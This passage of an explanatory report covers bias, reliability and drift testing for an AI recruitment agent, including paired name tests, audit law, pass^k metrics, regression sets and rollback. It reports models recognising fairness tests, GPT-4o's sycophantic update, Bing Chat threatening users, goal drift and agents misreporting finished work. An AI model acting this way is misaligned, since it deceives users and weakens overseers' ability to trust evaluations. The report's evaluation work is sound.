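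Models can also detect that they are being tested. Given one application under four different names, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment ranked all four as equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. Such a test yields no information, though the equal rankings don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also ranked candidates as equal when only a hobby differed. In a version that spread the names across applications of varying quality, the models mentioned unprompted that it was a fairness test in only 2 per cent of cases. An employer should likewise mix its invented applications with realistic ones and keep the two applications in each matched pair apart.

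A paired test can't detect a rule that applies to everyone but harms one group more, however often the test is repeated. If the agent rejects everyone with a career break, it will reject both Anna and Adam and pass the test, even though women may lose far more interviews to the rule than men do. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which a paired test is designed to detect, from disparate impact, which appears in the outcome figures. An employer needs to check for both. Names also suggest class and background, so a difference in how the agent treats two names isn't always a reaction to race.

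### What recent experiments found

Recent tests of yes-or-no decisions give little support to the common belief that AI hiring tools favour white men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back the White names 2.1 percentage points more often, choosing only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

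Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to shape a model's behaviour reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model, from 2023, and didn't test the explanation. They also note that a bias in favour of Black applicants or women is no fairer than the old one.

Even these gaps mostly disappear with newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56 per cent of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. However, the experiment used only 12 basic profiles in each field and very short instructions.

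Testing with short instructions may make models look fairer than they are in use. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points, favouring Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once this context was added. An employer should therefore test with its real job descriptions, selection criteria and instructions.

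The result of a bias test can also depend on which output is tested. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. They tested five older models on these résumés, each in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimated salary was higher for the male version, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. The lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men, so a tester who looked only at those lists might have passed a model that would fail a salary test.

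Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic". When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models gave the male version a higher estimate in the ordinary recruiter's role, and one of four did in the expert's role. This is still evidence of gender bias, but weaker than the main result. The adjectives still matter in practice because referees and candidates do use gendered language.

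These experiments all test models by asking them questions. Evidence from working systems is scarcer and mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines a recruitment system that recommended 100 candidates for each job. Women were consistently under-represented on these lists, and more so among the top recommendations than among the candidates whom human recruiters contacted. One possible reason is that the system had learned from a period when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. The system was a recommendation algorithm rather than an agent, but an agent that ranks people using past decisions could learn the same bias.

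*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a more encouraging field experiment, in which AI agents interviewed real applicants by voice. Compared with human-led interviews, the AI interviews were more consistent, and applicants were 12 per cent more likely to receive a job offer. In a survey, applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination, according to an article from the business school Chicago Booth. The survey measured applicants' impressions rather than selection rates, and people made the hiring decisions, so the result supports using an agent to ask the questions more than using one to rank the answers.

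The employer also cannot count on recruiters to correct a biased ranking. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose equally across groups.

### Bias in what the agent does along the way

The recruitment agent makes many choices before anyone sees a ranking, and each can put a group at a disadvantage. It therefore needs more testing than a chatbot that scores CVs, which produces only one answer to test.

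| The agent's choice | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | How many candidates get them, how many each, and on what subjects |
| Passing a case to a recruiter | How often, and how long the candidate then waits |
| Suggesting other vacancies | The type of job and its pay |
| Offering interview times | Days until the first available time |
| Remembering things | What the notes contain, and whether they change later scores |

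Suppose the agent questions 200 of the 800 women about career breaks, but only 60 of the 1,200 men, and 30 per cent of those it questions give up. Then 60 women and 18 men drop out before the ranking. If the tester counts only the applicants whom the agent ranked, the selection rates are 136 of 740 women and 264 of 1,182 men, and the impact ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.82. The agent then passes the four-fifths rule because its questions led some of the women to give up. To avoid this, the tester should count everyone who started an application and compare the groups at every stage. The action log already contains most of the data needed.

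There has been little research on such choices. In one part of Morla and colleagues' benchmark, a model could ask for one more piece of information before deciding on a candidate. It did so in 10 of 60 cases for Black women's names and in 5 of 60 for White women's, Hispanic women's and Hispanic men's. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference, and their statistical test found no bias. The model also never received the information it asked for, so the result reveals little about an agent that holds a real conversation and reacts to the answers.

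The evidence on memory is stronger. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an agent, using six models and three memory systems. In up to 30 per cent of the exchanges, the user added a prejudiced remark to an ordinary question, such as blaming a setback on some group's supposed failings. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the agent score people who differed only in a characteristic such as race, age or disability, and measured the gaps between the groups' average scores.

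With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, that spread grew by between 1.7 and 5.7 points on a 100-point scale after 80 exchanges, depending on the memory system. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed nearly flat. When the remarks concerned only one characteristic, bias also rose in about 70 per cent of the combinations with other characteristics, though about half would have risen by chance. The prejudiced remarks were artificially frequent, and nobody knows how much prejudice real recruiters express to their agents.

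Still, a recruiter could easily tell the agent that the last few older hires struggled with the software, and the agent could retrieve that remark when it next scores someone aged 58. Ma and colleagues found that a standing instruction to ignore biased history had a limited effect. They had more success with a separate model that labelled any bias in each memory before the agent used it. This cut the growth in bias by about half for DeepSeek-V3.1, but a small model in the same role was largely ineffective. For the recruitment agent, it is simpler to keep recruiters' remarks out of the ranking task altogether. The employer can check that this works by running the same paired applications with the agent's current memory and with an empty one.

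### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex and ethnicity, and tell applicants that they use the tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

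The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.77 figure and keep using the agent, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. Impact ratios for the final selection also do not show whom the agent questioned harder or kept waiting.

The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints and found errors in its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local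 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department did little checking on its own initiative and has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

These were possible failures to follow the law's procedures, so they don't show that the companies' tools were biased. But we can't yet tell from New York's experience whether compulsory audits reduce bias, because many employers may never have carried them out properly. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notice of AI use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A ban on discriminatory results gives employers a reason to test even without a prescribed audit, provided that the ban is enforced.

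### The sensitive data a test requires

Computing an impact ratio requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In the EU, the GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not in this category, so comparing men with women raises fewer legal problems than comparing ethnic groups or testing for disability bias.

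The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this legal basis to AI models and systems more widely. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the processing must be strictly necessary, and organisations must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. They must also pseudonymise the data, control who can see it, limit sharing and delete it in good time.

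The amendment permits this kind of testing but does not require it. Employers have a reason to avoid testing, because if they find a gap, a rejected applicant might use the results as evidence against them. In the Workday case, the applicants could not obtain even the existing test data. But an employer that does not test also takes a risk, because applicants can still sue over the outcome and it will have no evidence that it tried to prevent the problem.

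For the recruitment agent, the employer can ask for these details on an optional form after the candidate has applied. The form should explain that neither the agent nor the recruiters will see the answers. The testers then receive codes in place of names. If people who leave the form blank are interviewed less often than those who fill it in, the ratio may be misleading. Paired tests avoid this problem because the applicants are invented. They can also help meet the requirement to consider synthetic data first, but they can't replace figures on what happened to real people.

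### When to repeat the tests

The employer can compute impact ratios every month, combining the last three months of data for smaller groups. It should run the paired tests before launch and again whenever the provider or the employer changes the model, instructions, selection criteria or tools. Replacing the model can reverse a bias. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. An employer that corrected for GPT-3.5's bias and then upgraded could have ended up discriminating against White applicants.

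Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the employer makes ten comparisons a month and counts a gap as a warning when it has less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, it should expect about one false alarm every two months. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.5 per cent for ten. But the gap between 22 and 17 per cent, which has about a 0.6 per cent probability of arising by chance, would then narrowly fail to count as a warning. The employer should therefore choose one or two main comparisons in advance, judge those by the 5 per cent threshold, and use the stricter one for the rest.

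A clear failure in a paired test after an update is a good reason to go back to the previous version, or to have recruiters do the ranking until the provider fixes the fault. If the agent passes the paired tests but the monthly ratio has fallen, the cause is more likely to be a selection criterion, a different mix of applicants, or some other change in how the agent behaves.

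## Measuring reliability and catching changes in behaviour

A falling impact ratio may be the first sign that the recruitment agent no longer works as it did at launch. To confirm this, the employer needs a baseline for comparison, so it measures the agent's reliability before release and repeats the measurements for as long as the agent runs.

### Average success and consistency

Testers measure reliability by giving the agent the same task several times, such as booking an interview for one invented candidate. The results can differ between runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The average success rate, which is the share of all runs that succeed, indicates roughly how many of the 400 monthly bookings will go wrong. It doesn't show whether every booking has some chance of failing or the same ones fail every time.

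*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that separates the two cases, called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values.

| | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 (0.9 to the eighth power) |
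| Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Agent B is easier to manage because testers can find the tasks it fails, perhaps every booking across time zones, and give them to a person, whereas Agent A could fail on any task. But until someone finds Agent B's faults, they affect the same candidates every time, and those candidates may well share a nationality or a disability. The list of failures is therefore worth reading even when pass^k is high.

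To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute:

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a task succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so its estimate is 0.20.

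Using (c/n)^k instead overestimates the agent's reliability on average. Suppose a task's true success rate is 90 per cent and testers run it ten times. In about a third of such tests, all ten runs succeed and both methods give 1. Averaged over all possible results, the first method gives the correct value of 0.43 for k = 8, while (c/n)^k gives 0.55.

Providers may instead quote pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions an agent can produce but doesn't produce consistently. Pass@k is useful to developers and to anyone who can discard bad attempts, but it means little for an agent that emails candidates, because they receive the first attempt.

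### What current agents achieve

In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o handled about 61 per cent of simulated shop customers' requests correctly on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since, and the gap remains on hard tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on audit tasks, with these results:

| Model | Average success | pass^8 |
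|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The last two have the same average, but GLM-5.2 is closer to Agent B and Kimi K3 to Agent A.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, including IT and HR support, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar average success rates, 66.5 and 65.4 per cent, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 241 tasks and GPT-5.4 on only 128. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3 per cent but succeeded every time on 231 tasks. An employer choosing between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra by average success would therefore have got the less consistent agent. Li and colleagues use the shortcut formula to report pass^20, the share of tasks on which an agent passes all 20 attempts.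 The formula gives 30.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, but the share in the tests was 25.2 per cent.

On easier tasks the best models are much more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involved calling other software. For leading models, the rate of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, but for the small model GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. Across all 19 models, pass^5 ranged from 42 to 86 per cent, while the share of tasks completed at least once in five attempts ranged only from 85 to 92 per cent. Almost any of them would therefore have looked good to a tester who counted only the best attempt. Consistency depends on both the model and the work, so the employer has to test with its own tasks.

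An agent's overall score can also stay nearly constant across runs while its results on individual cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

Measured reliability also depends on how testers judge success. Li and colleagues compared the final state of each database with the correct one, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change. Of almost 80,000 failed runs, 81 per cent had ended normally after the agent changed something, and many would have looked complete to anyone reading the conversation. For the recruitment agent, testers should check the calendar, applicant database and outgoing mail for one correct booking and one confirmation, and confirm that nothing else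 has changed.

Adding tasks usually improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones. Li and colleagues' figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from 10,140 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way. The actual margin is 3.7 points, because 20 attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

### Reworded requests and faulty tools

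A robustness test repeats the ordinary tasks under problems that occur in real use, such as candidates' typing errors or calendar failures, and divides the new success rate by the original one. If the agent books 92 of 100 interviews correctly in ordinary tests and 80 of 100 when candidates phrase their messages differently, its robustness to rewording is 80/92, or 0.87.

The fullest set of such tests comes from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve measures in four groups:

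- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with rewording, tool faults and changed data formats.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

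They applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One required web research and file handling, and the other was a cleaned-up part of τ-bench. Each model did every task five times, then again with five rewordings, with tool faults and with altered data formats. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models were better at judging their own confidence and broke fewer rules, but were only slightly more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

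This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability don't necessarily rise together. The overall score is less solid. It weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, which is a choice, and it counts steady costs and similar steps as part of consistency, though an employer may not care whether the agent reads the CV or the job description first. The τ-bench part also had only 26 tasks, so each counts for almost 4 percentage points.

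Rabanser and colleagues found that models coped well with tool faults but varied widely in how they handled rewording. The fault test was mild, though. In the published procedure, one call in five hits a fault, but the test software retries the call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. The agent has to deal with a fault in only about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

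Other results suggest that faults are still a serious problem. Li and colleagues attributed 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5's failures to tool errors, unsuccessful lookups or unmet conditions from which the agent didn't recover. That figure is probably too high, because they counted every failed run that contained such an event, even if something else had also gone wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examined faults in which a tool may do all or part of its work without properly confirming it. On a task to activate a customer's account, an ordinary agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time when faults were rare and 64 per cent when they were common. With added software that verified tool calls, it succeeded every time. On an invoicing task, the software made almost no difference.

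The recruitment agent could have the same problem if the email service sends a confirmation email and then times out. If the agent treats the time-out as a failure, it will send the email again. Testers should include this case, along with the calendar error that led to the rejection in run 1183. They should also change the calendar's time format from "14:00" to "2:00 PM", rename some of its fields and make it return an empty list.

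Employers can improve consistency as well as measure it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what counted as success raised pass^3 from 45 to 58 per cent for GPT-5 and from 61 to 67 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewriters could see how the tests were marked, so an ordinary employer might gain less. But it takes little effort to replace "book a suitable time" with "book the earliest free hour at least two working days away".

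Turning off a model's random choice of words does not make its behaviour fully consistent. It made two smaller models more consistent and a third less consistent, and all three still failed on tasks they had solved before. Some variation has other sources, such as tiny differences in how busy servers do arithmetic.

### Minimum results before launch

The employer should decide what results it will accept before it sees any. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. A single combined score would let fast, accurate booking compensate for a leaked medical note. Suitable minimums for the recruitment agent might be:

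| Measure | Test | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 100 tasks, eight runs each | 97% |
| Consistency | The same 800 runs | pass^8 of 0.90 |
| Rewording | The same tasks in five other wordings | 0.97 of the ordinary success rate |
| Tool faults | Errors, time-outs and empty replies | No rejection request or duplicate email caused by a fault |
| Forbidden actions | Every run | None |

These numbers are based on judgements about harm, and another employer could reasonably choose others. If bookings are easy to correct, 95 per cent might be enough. Even if the agent meets the standard in the last row, with no forbidden action in 800 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.4 per cent (3/800), or seven or eight forbidden actions a month among 2,000 applications. This is another reason to block such actions with permissions rather than rely on a clean test.

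IMDA also recommends testing whether the agent follows policy and uses its tools correctly. Rabanser and colleagues would hold agents that act alone to a higher standard than those whose work a person checks. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a recruiter who checks its work, but it is not reliable enough to replace the recruiter.

### Why behaviour changes after launch

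Behaviour drift has several causes, and they need different remedies.

**Model updates** are the best documented. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether numbers were prime 97.6 per cent of the time, and the June version 2.4 per cent. The share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

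Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton reliability study, showed that these results didn't mean the model had become less capable. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. The code failed mainly because the June version added formatting marks around it, which the test didn't remove. Those marks would still have broken software that expected plain code, so a company running such software would have needed to know about the change.

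OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 had more serious effects. The model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A fixed set of tests detects only the changes it measures, so the employer should also have recruiters read some conversations before each update and take any unease seriously.

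**Editing instructions or tools** can affect an agent's behaviour as much as changing its model. In Diep's disclosure tests, adding a single line made models far more likely to acknowledge being AI. IMDA added advice on change management in its May 2026 revision because small changes can have outsized effects, particularly in complex systems. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the screen's appearance, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61 to 56 per cent. The employer may not have made the change, since a calendar supplier can redesign a page or rename a field without telling anyone.

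**Accumulated memory** changes an agent's behaviour even when its model and instructions stay the same. The clearest evidence so far comes from Ma and colleagues' experiments, in which prejudiced remarks in an agent's memory widened the gaps between its scores for different groups.

**Long runs** can cause an agent to drift from its original goal. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, it professed love for a journalist and threatened users during long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) later measured drift by giving agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and exposing them to competing aims. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest version, but every model drifted to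 some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, which mostly kept to the goal, but several drifted when continuing a record begun by a weaker agent. A provider that uses a cheaper model for the first half of a candidate interview and a better one for the second should test that combination.

Long tasks don't always fail in the way simple arithmetic predicts. The earlier estimate that a ten-step booking goes right 82 per cent of the time assumed that errors at each step are independent. Wan and colleagues tested this assumption with chains of up to 20 linked subtasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 per cent of single subtasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35 per cent of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the graders didn't check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because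 an agent that can do one part of a job tends to be able to do the others. On the longest chains, excluding some that no model could pass, 77 per cent of failed runs did all the work correctly but reported the result wrongly. A booking agent that failed this way would, for example, enter the correct time in the calendar but give the wrong time in the email.

**Changed inputs** can lower results even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose it handles 95 per cent of ordinary CVs correctly but only 80 per cent of those with long project portfolios. If portfolios rise from 10 to 40 per cent of applications, its success rate falls from 93.5 to 89 per cent. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a practice from vehicle safety that helps here. Engineers define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it is operating outside them and switch to a safe fallback. The recruitment agent's conditions might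 be CVs in English or French of up to ten pages, with anything else going to a recruiter.

Each cause leaves a different pattern in the results, which helps testers to find it.

| What changed | What testers are likely to see |
|---|---|
| Model, instructions or tools | Results on fixed test tasks move suddenly, often on a known date |
| Memory | Fixed tasks give worse results with the current memory than with an empty one |
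| Length of runs | Late steps fail more often than similar early ones |
| Inputs | Fixed tasks give the same results as before, while live results get worse |

### A regression set that falls from 460 to 440

The fixed tasks make up a regression set, which testers rerun after every change and at regular intervals. For the recruitment agent, it might contain 500 invented cases that match the real mix of vacancies and candidates, including awkward ones. Whenever the employer fixes a fault, it should add the case that revealed it, so that testers would notice if a later update brought back the error in run 1183, for example.

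At launch the agent passes 460 of the 500 tasks. After a model update it passes 440. The obvious test treats the two results as separate samples, as with the selection rates of men and women:

z = (0.92 − 0.88) / √[0.90 × 0.10 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.04 / 0.019 ≈ 2.1

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. That suggests a real difference, but it is hardly enough evidence to reject an update that also fixes a security flaw.

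This calculation ignores the fact that the agent did the same 500 tasks both times. Matching the results task by task gives more information.

| | Passes after the update | Fails after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 434 | 26 |
| Failed before | 6 | 34 |

The 468 tasks with the same result both times reveal nothing about the change, so the paired test uses only the other 32:

z = (26 − 6) / √(26 + 6) = 20 / 5.7 ≈ 3.5

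Chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 2,000 comparisons, so the update almost certainly made the agent worse at these tasks. This is McNemar's test, used earlier for the paired applications. With the same small correction, z is 3.4. The unpaired test was weaker because it allowed for one sample having harder tasks, which is impossible when the tasks are the same.

Some of the 32 results may have changed only because the agent is inconsistent. The paired test allows for this, because if the update made no difference, about 16 tasks would change from pass to fail and about 16 from fail to pass. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a stricter measure, running each task several times and counting it as passed only if every run succeeds. Applying this measure to the regression set would also detect an update that makes the agent less consistent without changing its average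 success rate.

Two mistakes in building the set can make an agent seem to drift when it hasn't changed. One is to keep only tasks that the agent passed on its first attempt. Some of those passes were lucky, so the next run will look worse. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated recorded runs and found that successes tended to get worse and failures tended to get better, so the average hardly moved. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five repeats, it passed only 12 every time. The other mistake is to update the language model that marks the answers between runs. Testers should keep the marker's version fixed too, and check by hand a sample of the tasks whose result changed.

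The 26 new failures are worth reading whatever the value of z. If 20 of them involve candidates who ask for a different interview time, the provider can start by checking how the agent handles those requests. If one is a rejection sent to the wrong person, the employer should stop the update even if the other 499 tasks pass.

### Why weekly tests give false alarms

An employer that reruns the test set every week and treats any result significant at the 5 per cent level as an alarm should expect 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05). If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent (1 − 0.95^52). After the third false alarm, staff will probably stop investigating.

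Dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests, as with repeated bias tests, gives a threshold of about 0.1 per cent, which requires z to be at least 3.3. The paired result of 3.5 still raises an alarm, but the unpaired 2.1 doesn't. Smaller losses go unnoticed under this stricter threshold. With 32 changed results, the agent would have to lose about 20 tasks net, or 4 per cent of the set, to raise an alarm.

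A more practical remedy is to keep the 5 per cent level as a prompt to test again. Testers rerun the set on both the launch version and the current one, and raise the alarm only if the second comparison also fails. The probability of two independent false results in a row is 0.25 per cent, or about one such pair every eight years of weekly tests. This adds two test runs on the few occasions when the first result looks bad. After a known change, such as a new model, the employer doesn't need the weekly threshold, because it is testing one specific suspicion.

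Each test result should be compared with that of the launch version or the last formally approved version. If an agent passed two fewer tasks each week, a comparison with the previous week would never trigger an alarm, but after ten weeks the agent would be 20 tasks below its baseline.

A regression set also can't detect changes in the inputs the agent receives, because its own inputs are fixed. To detect these changes, the employer should track live figures such as the share of CVs in each format, the number of tool errors per run and how often recruiters overrule the agent. Every quarter it can add 50 tasks based on recent applications. It should report the results on these separately, because combining them with the original 500 would make the score no longer comparable with the baseline.

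### Controlling changes

The simplest protection against unannounced changes is version pinning, which means using a dated version of the model that stays the same. Many model developers offer such versions, and the employer can require the provider to use one. The employer can then choose when to switch and test the new version first. Pinning has limits, because developers retire old versions and the tools an agent uses, such as a calendar, can still change.

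Every change to the model, instructions, tools, memory settings or selection criteria should then go through the same steps:

1. Someone writes down what will change, why, and what could go wrong. Separate changes go through separately where possible, so that testers can tell which one caused a fault.
2. Testers run the regression set and the robustness tests on the old and new versions, and repeat the paired bias tests.
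3. The head of recruitment approves the change, after checking whether it might count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.
4. The new version works in the background on real applications, without contacting anyone or changing any record, and testers compare its decisions with the old version's.
5. It takes over a few vacancies, then more, then all of them.

The amount of testing can vary with the risk. Correcting a spelling mistake in the greeting doesn't need six weeks of trials, but it should still go through the regression set because small edits can have surprising effects. An urgent security fix may have to go live first, with the remaining tests run afterwards.

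In the fifth step, the employer should divide the work by vacancy, not by applicant, so that the same version scores everyone competing for the same job. Each stage also needs to include enough applications to reveal serious errors. If the new version makes a serious error in 1 per cent of applications, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 will contain none (0.99^100). For the first 300, the chance is about 5 per cent.

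Rollback means returning to the previous version. It works only if the employer or the provider has kept everything that version needs, including its instructions, tool settings and a copy of its memory from before the change. The conditions for rolling back should be written down beforehand, because people will find reasons to wait during a busy recruitment campaign. Examples of such conditions are any message sent to the wrong person, or a repeated failure on the regression set.

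A rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't withdraw the advice the updated version had given. After restoring the old recruitment agent, the employer has to search the action log for every case the faulty version handled, reopen wrongful rejections and correct any wrong bookings.

### Whether a good record justifies more autonomy

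Researchers disagree on whether the employer should drop some of the approvals after a year of good results. Cheng and colleagues' staged model supports doing so, since it gives an agent more autonomy as its measured performance allows. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object that this treats an agent like a new employee. A person who behaves well for years may have a stable character, which gives some reason to trust them in unforeseen situations, but an agent's steady behaviour may show only that conditions have stayed close to those it was trained for. They conclude that an agent's record has "no predictive validity for novel or adversarial conditions".

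That conclusion seems too strong, because robustness tests deliberately create unfamiliar conditions and some agents cope with them better than others. The paper is also a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how well past results predict later ones. But its central point is sound, and it treats past performance as legitimate evidence about software under known conditions. The agent's performance on twelve months of ordinary CVs is almost no guide to how it will react to the first one that contains planted instructions.

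An agent's record under supervision is also less reliable evidence if the supervision was poor. The employer should count recruiters' approvals in the agent's favour only if the recruiters also caught the fake applications planted to test them.

The employer can still use the record if it extends the agent's autonomy one action at a time. Suppose the agent made 2,400 bookings in six months, with 12 faults, all of which staff corrected before the interview. That is a good reason to let the agent reschedule interviews without asking a recruiter, within the same calendar and for the same kinds of vacancy, but not to let it send rejections on its own. Even if only 1 per cent of rejections were wrong, 16 people a month would lose an interview they deserved, and few of them would find out. When the provider replaces the model, the new version has no record of its own, so the extra permission should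 lapse until that version has passed the same tests.

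## Having the evidence checked by outsiders

The employer produced most of the evidence about the recruitment agent, and the rest came from a company that wants to keep selling the product. Both have reasons to interpret doubtful results in the agent's favour. Rejected applicants, regulators and the employer's own board may therefore want someone else to check the evidence. How much they learn depends on what the checker can see and who chooses the checker.

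| Who checks | What they usually see | What they can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The action log, the register and the staff | Whether people follow the employer's own rules | They work for the employer |
| Certifiers | Policies, selected records and interviews | Whether a company manages AI as a standard requires | The company pays them and defines the scope |
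| Researchers using public documents | Websites, manuals and published test results | What companies disclose, and how they compare | Unpublished evidence is out of reach |
| Evaluators with inside access | Unreleased models, internal tests and training records | Whether a developer's safety claims hold up | The developer limits access and can ask for redactions |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Whether a company has broken the law | They often act only after a complaint |

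Internal auditors will probably do most of the checking at an ordinary employer, because they already have access to everything. They should report to the board or its audit committee rather than to the head of recruitment, whose work they are checking. Even then, their findings won't reassure an applicant who distrusts the whole company.

### What a sample of runs can prove

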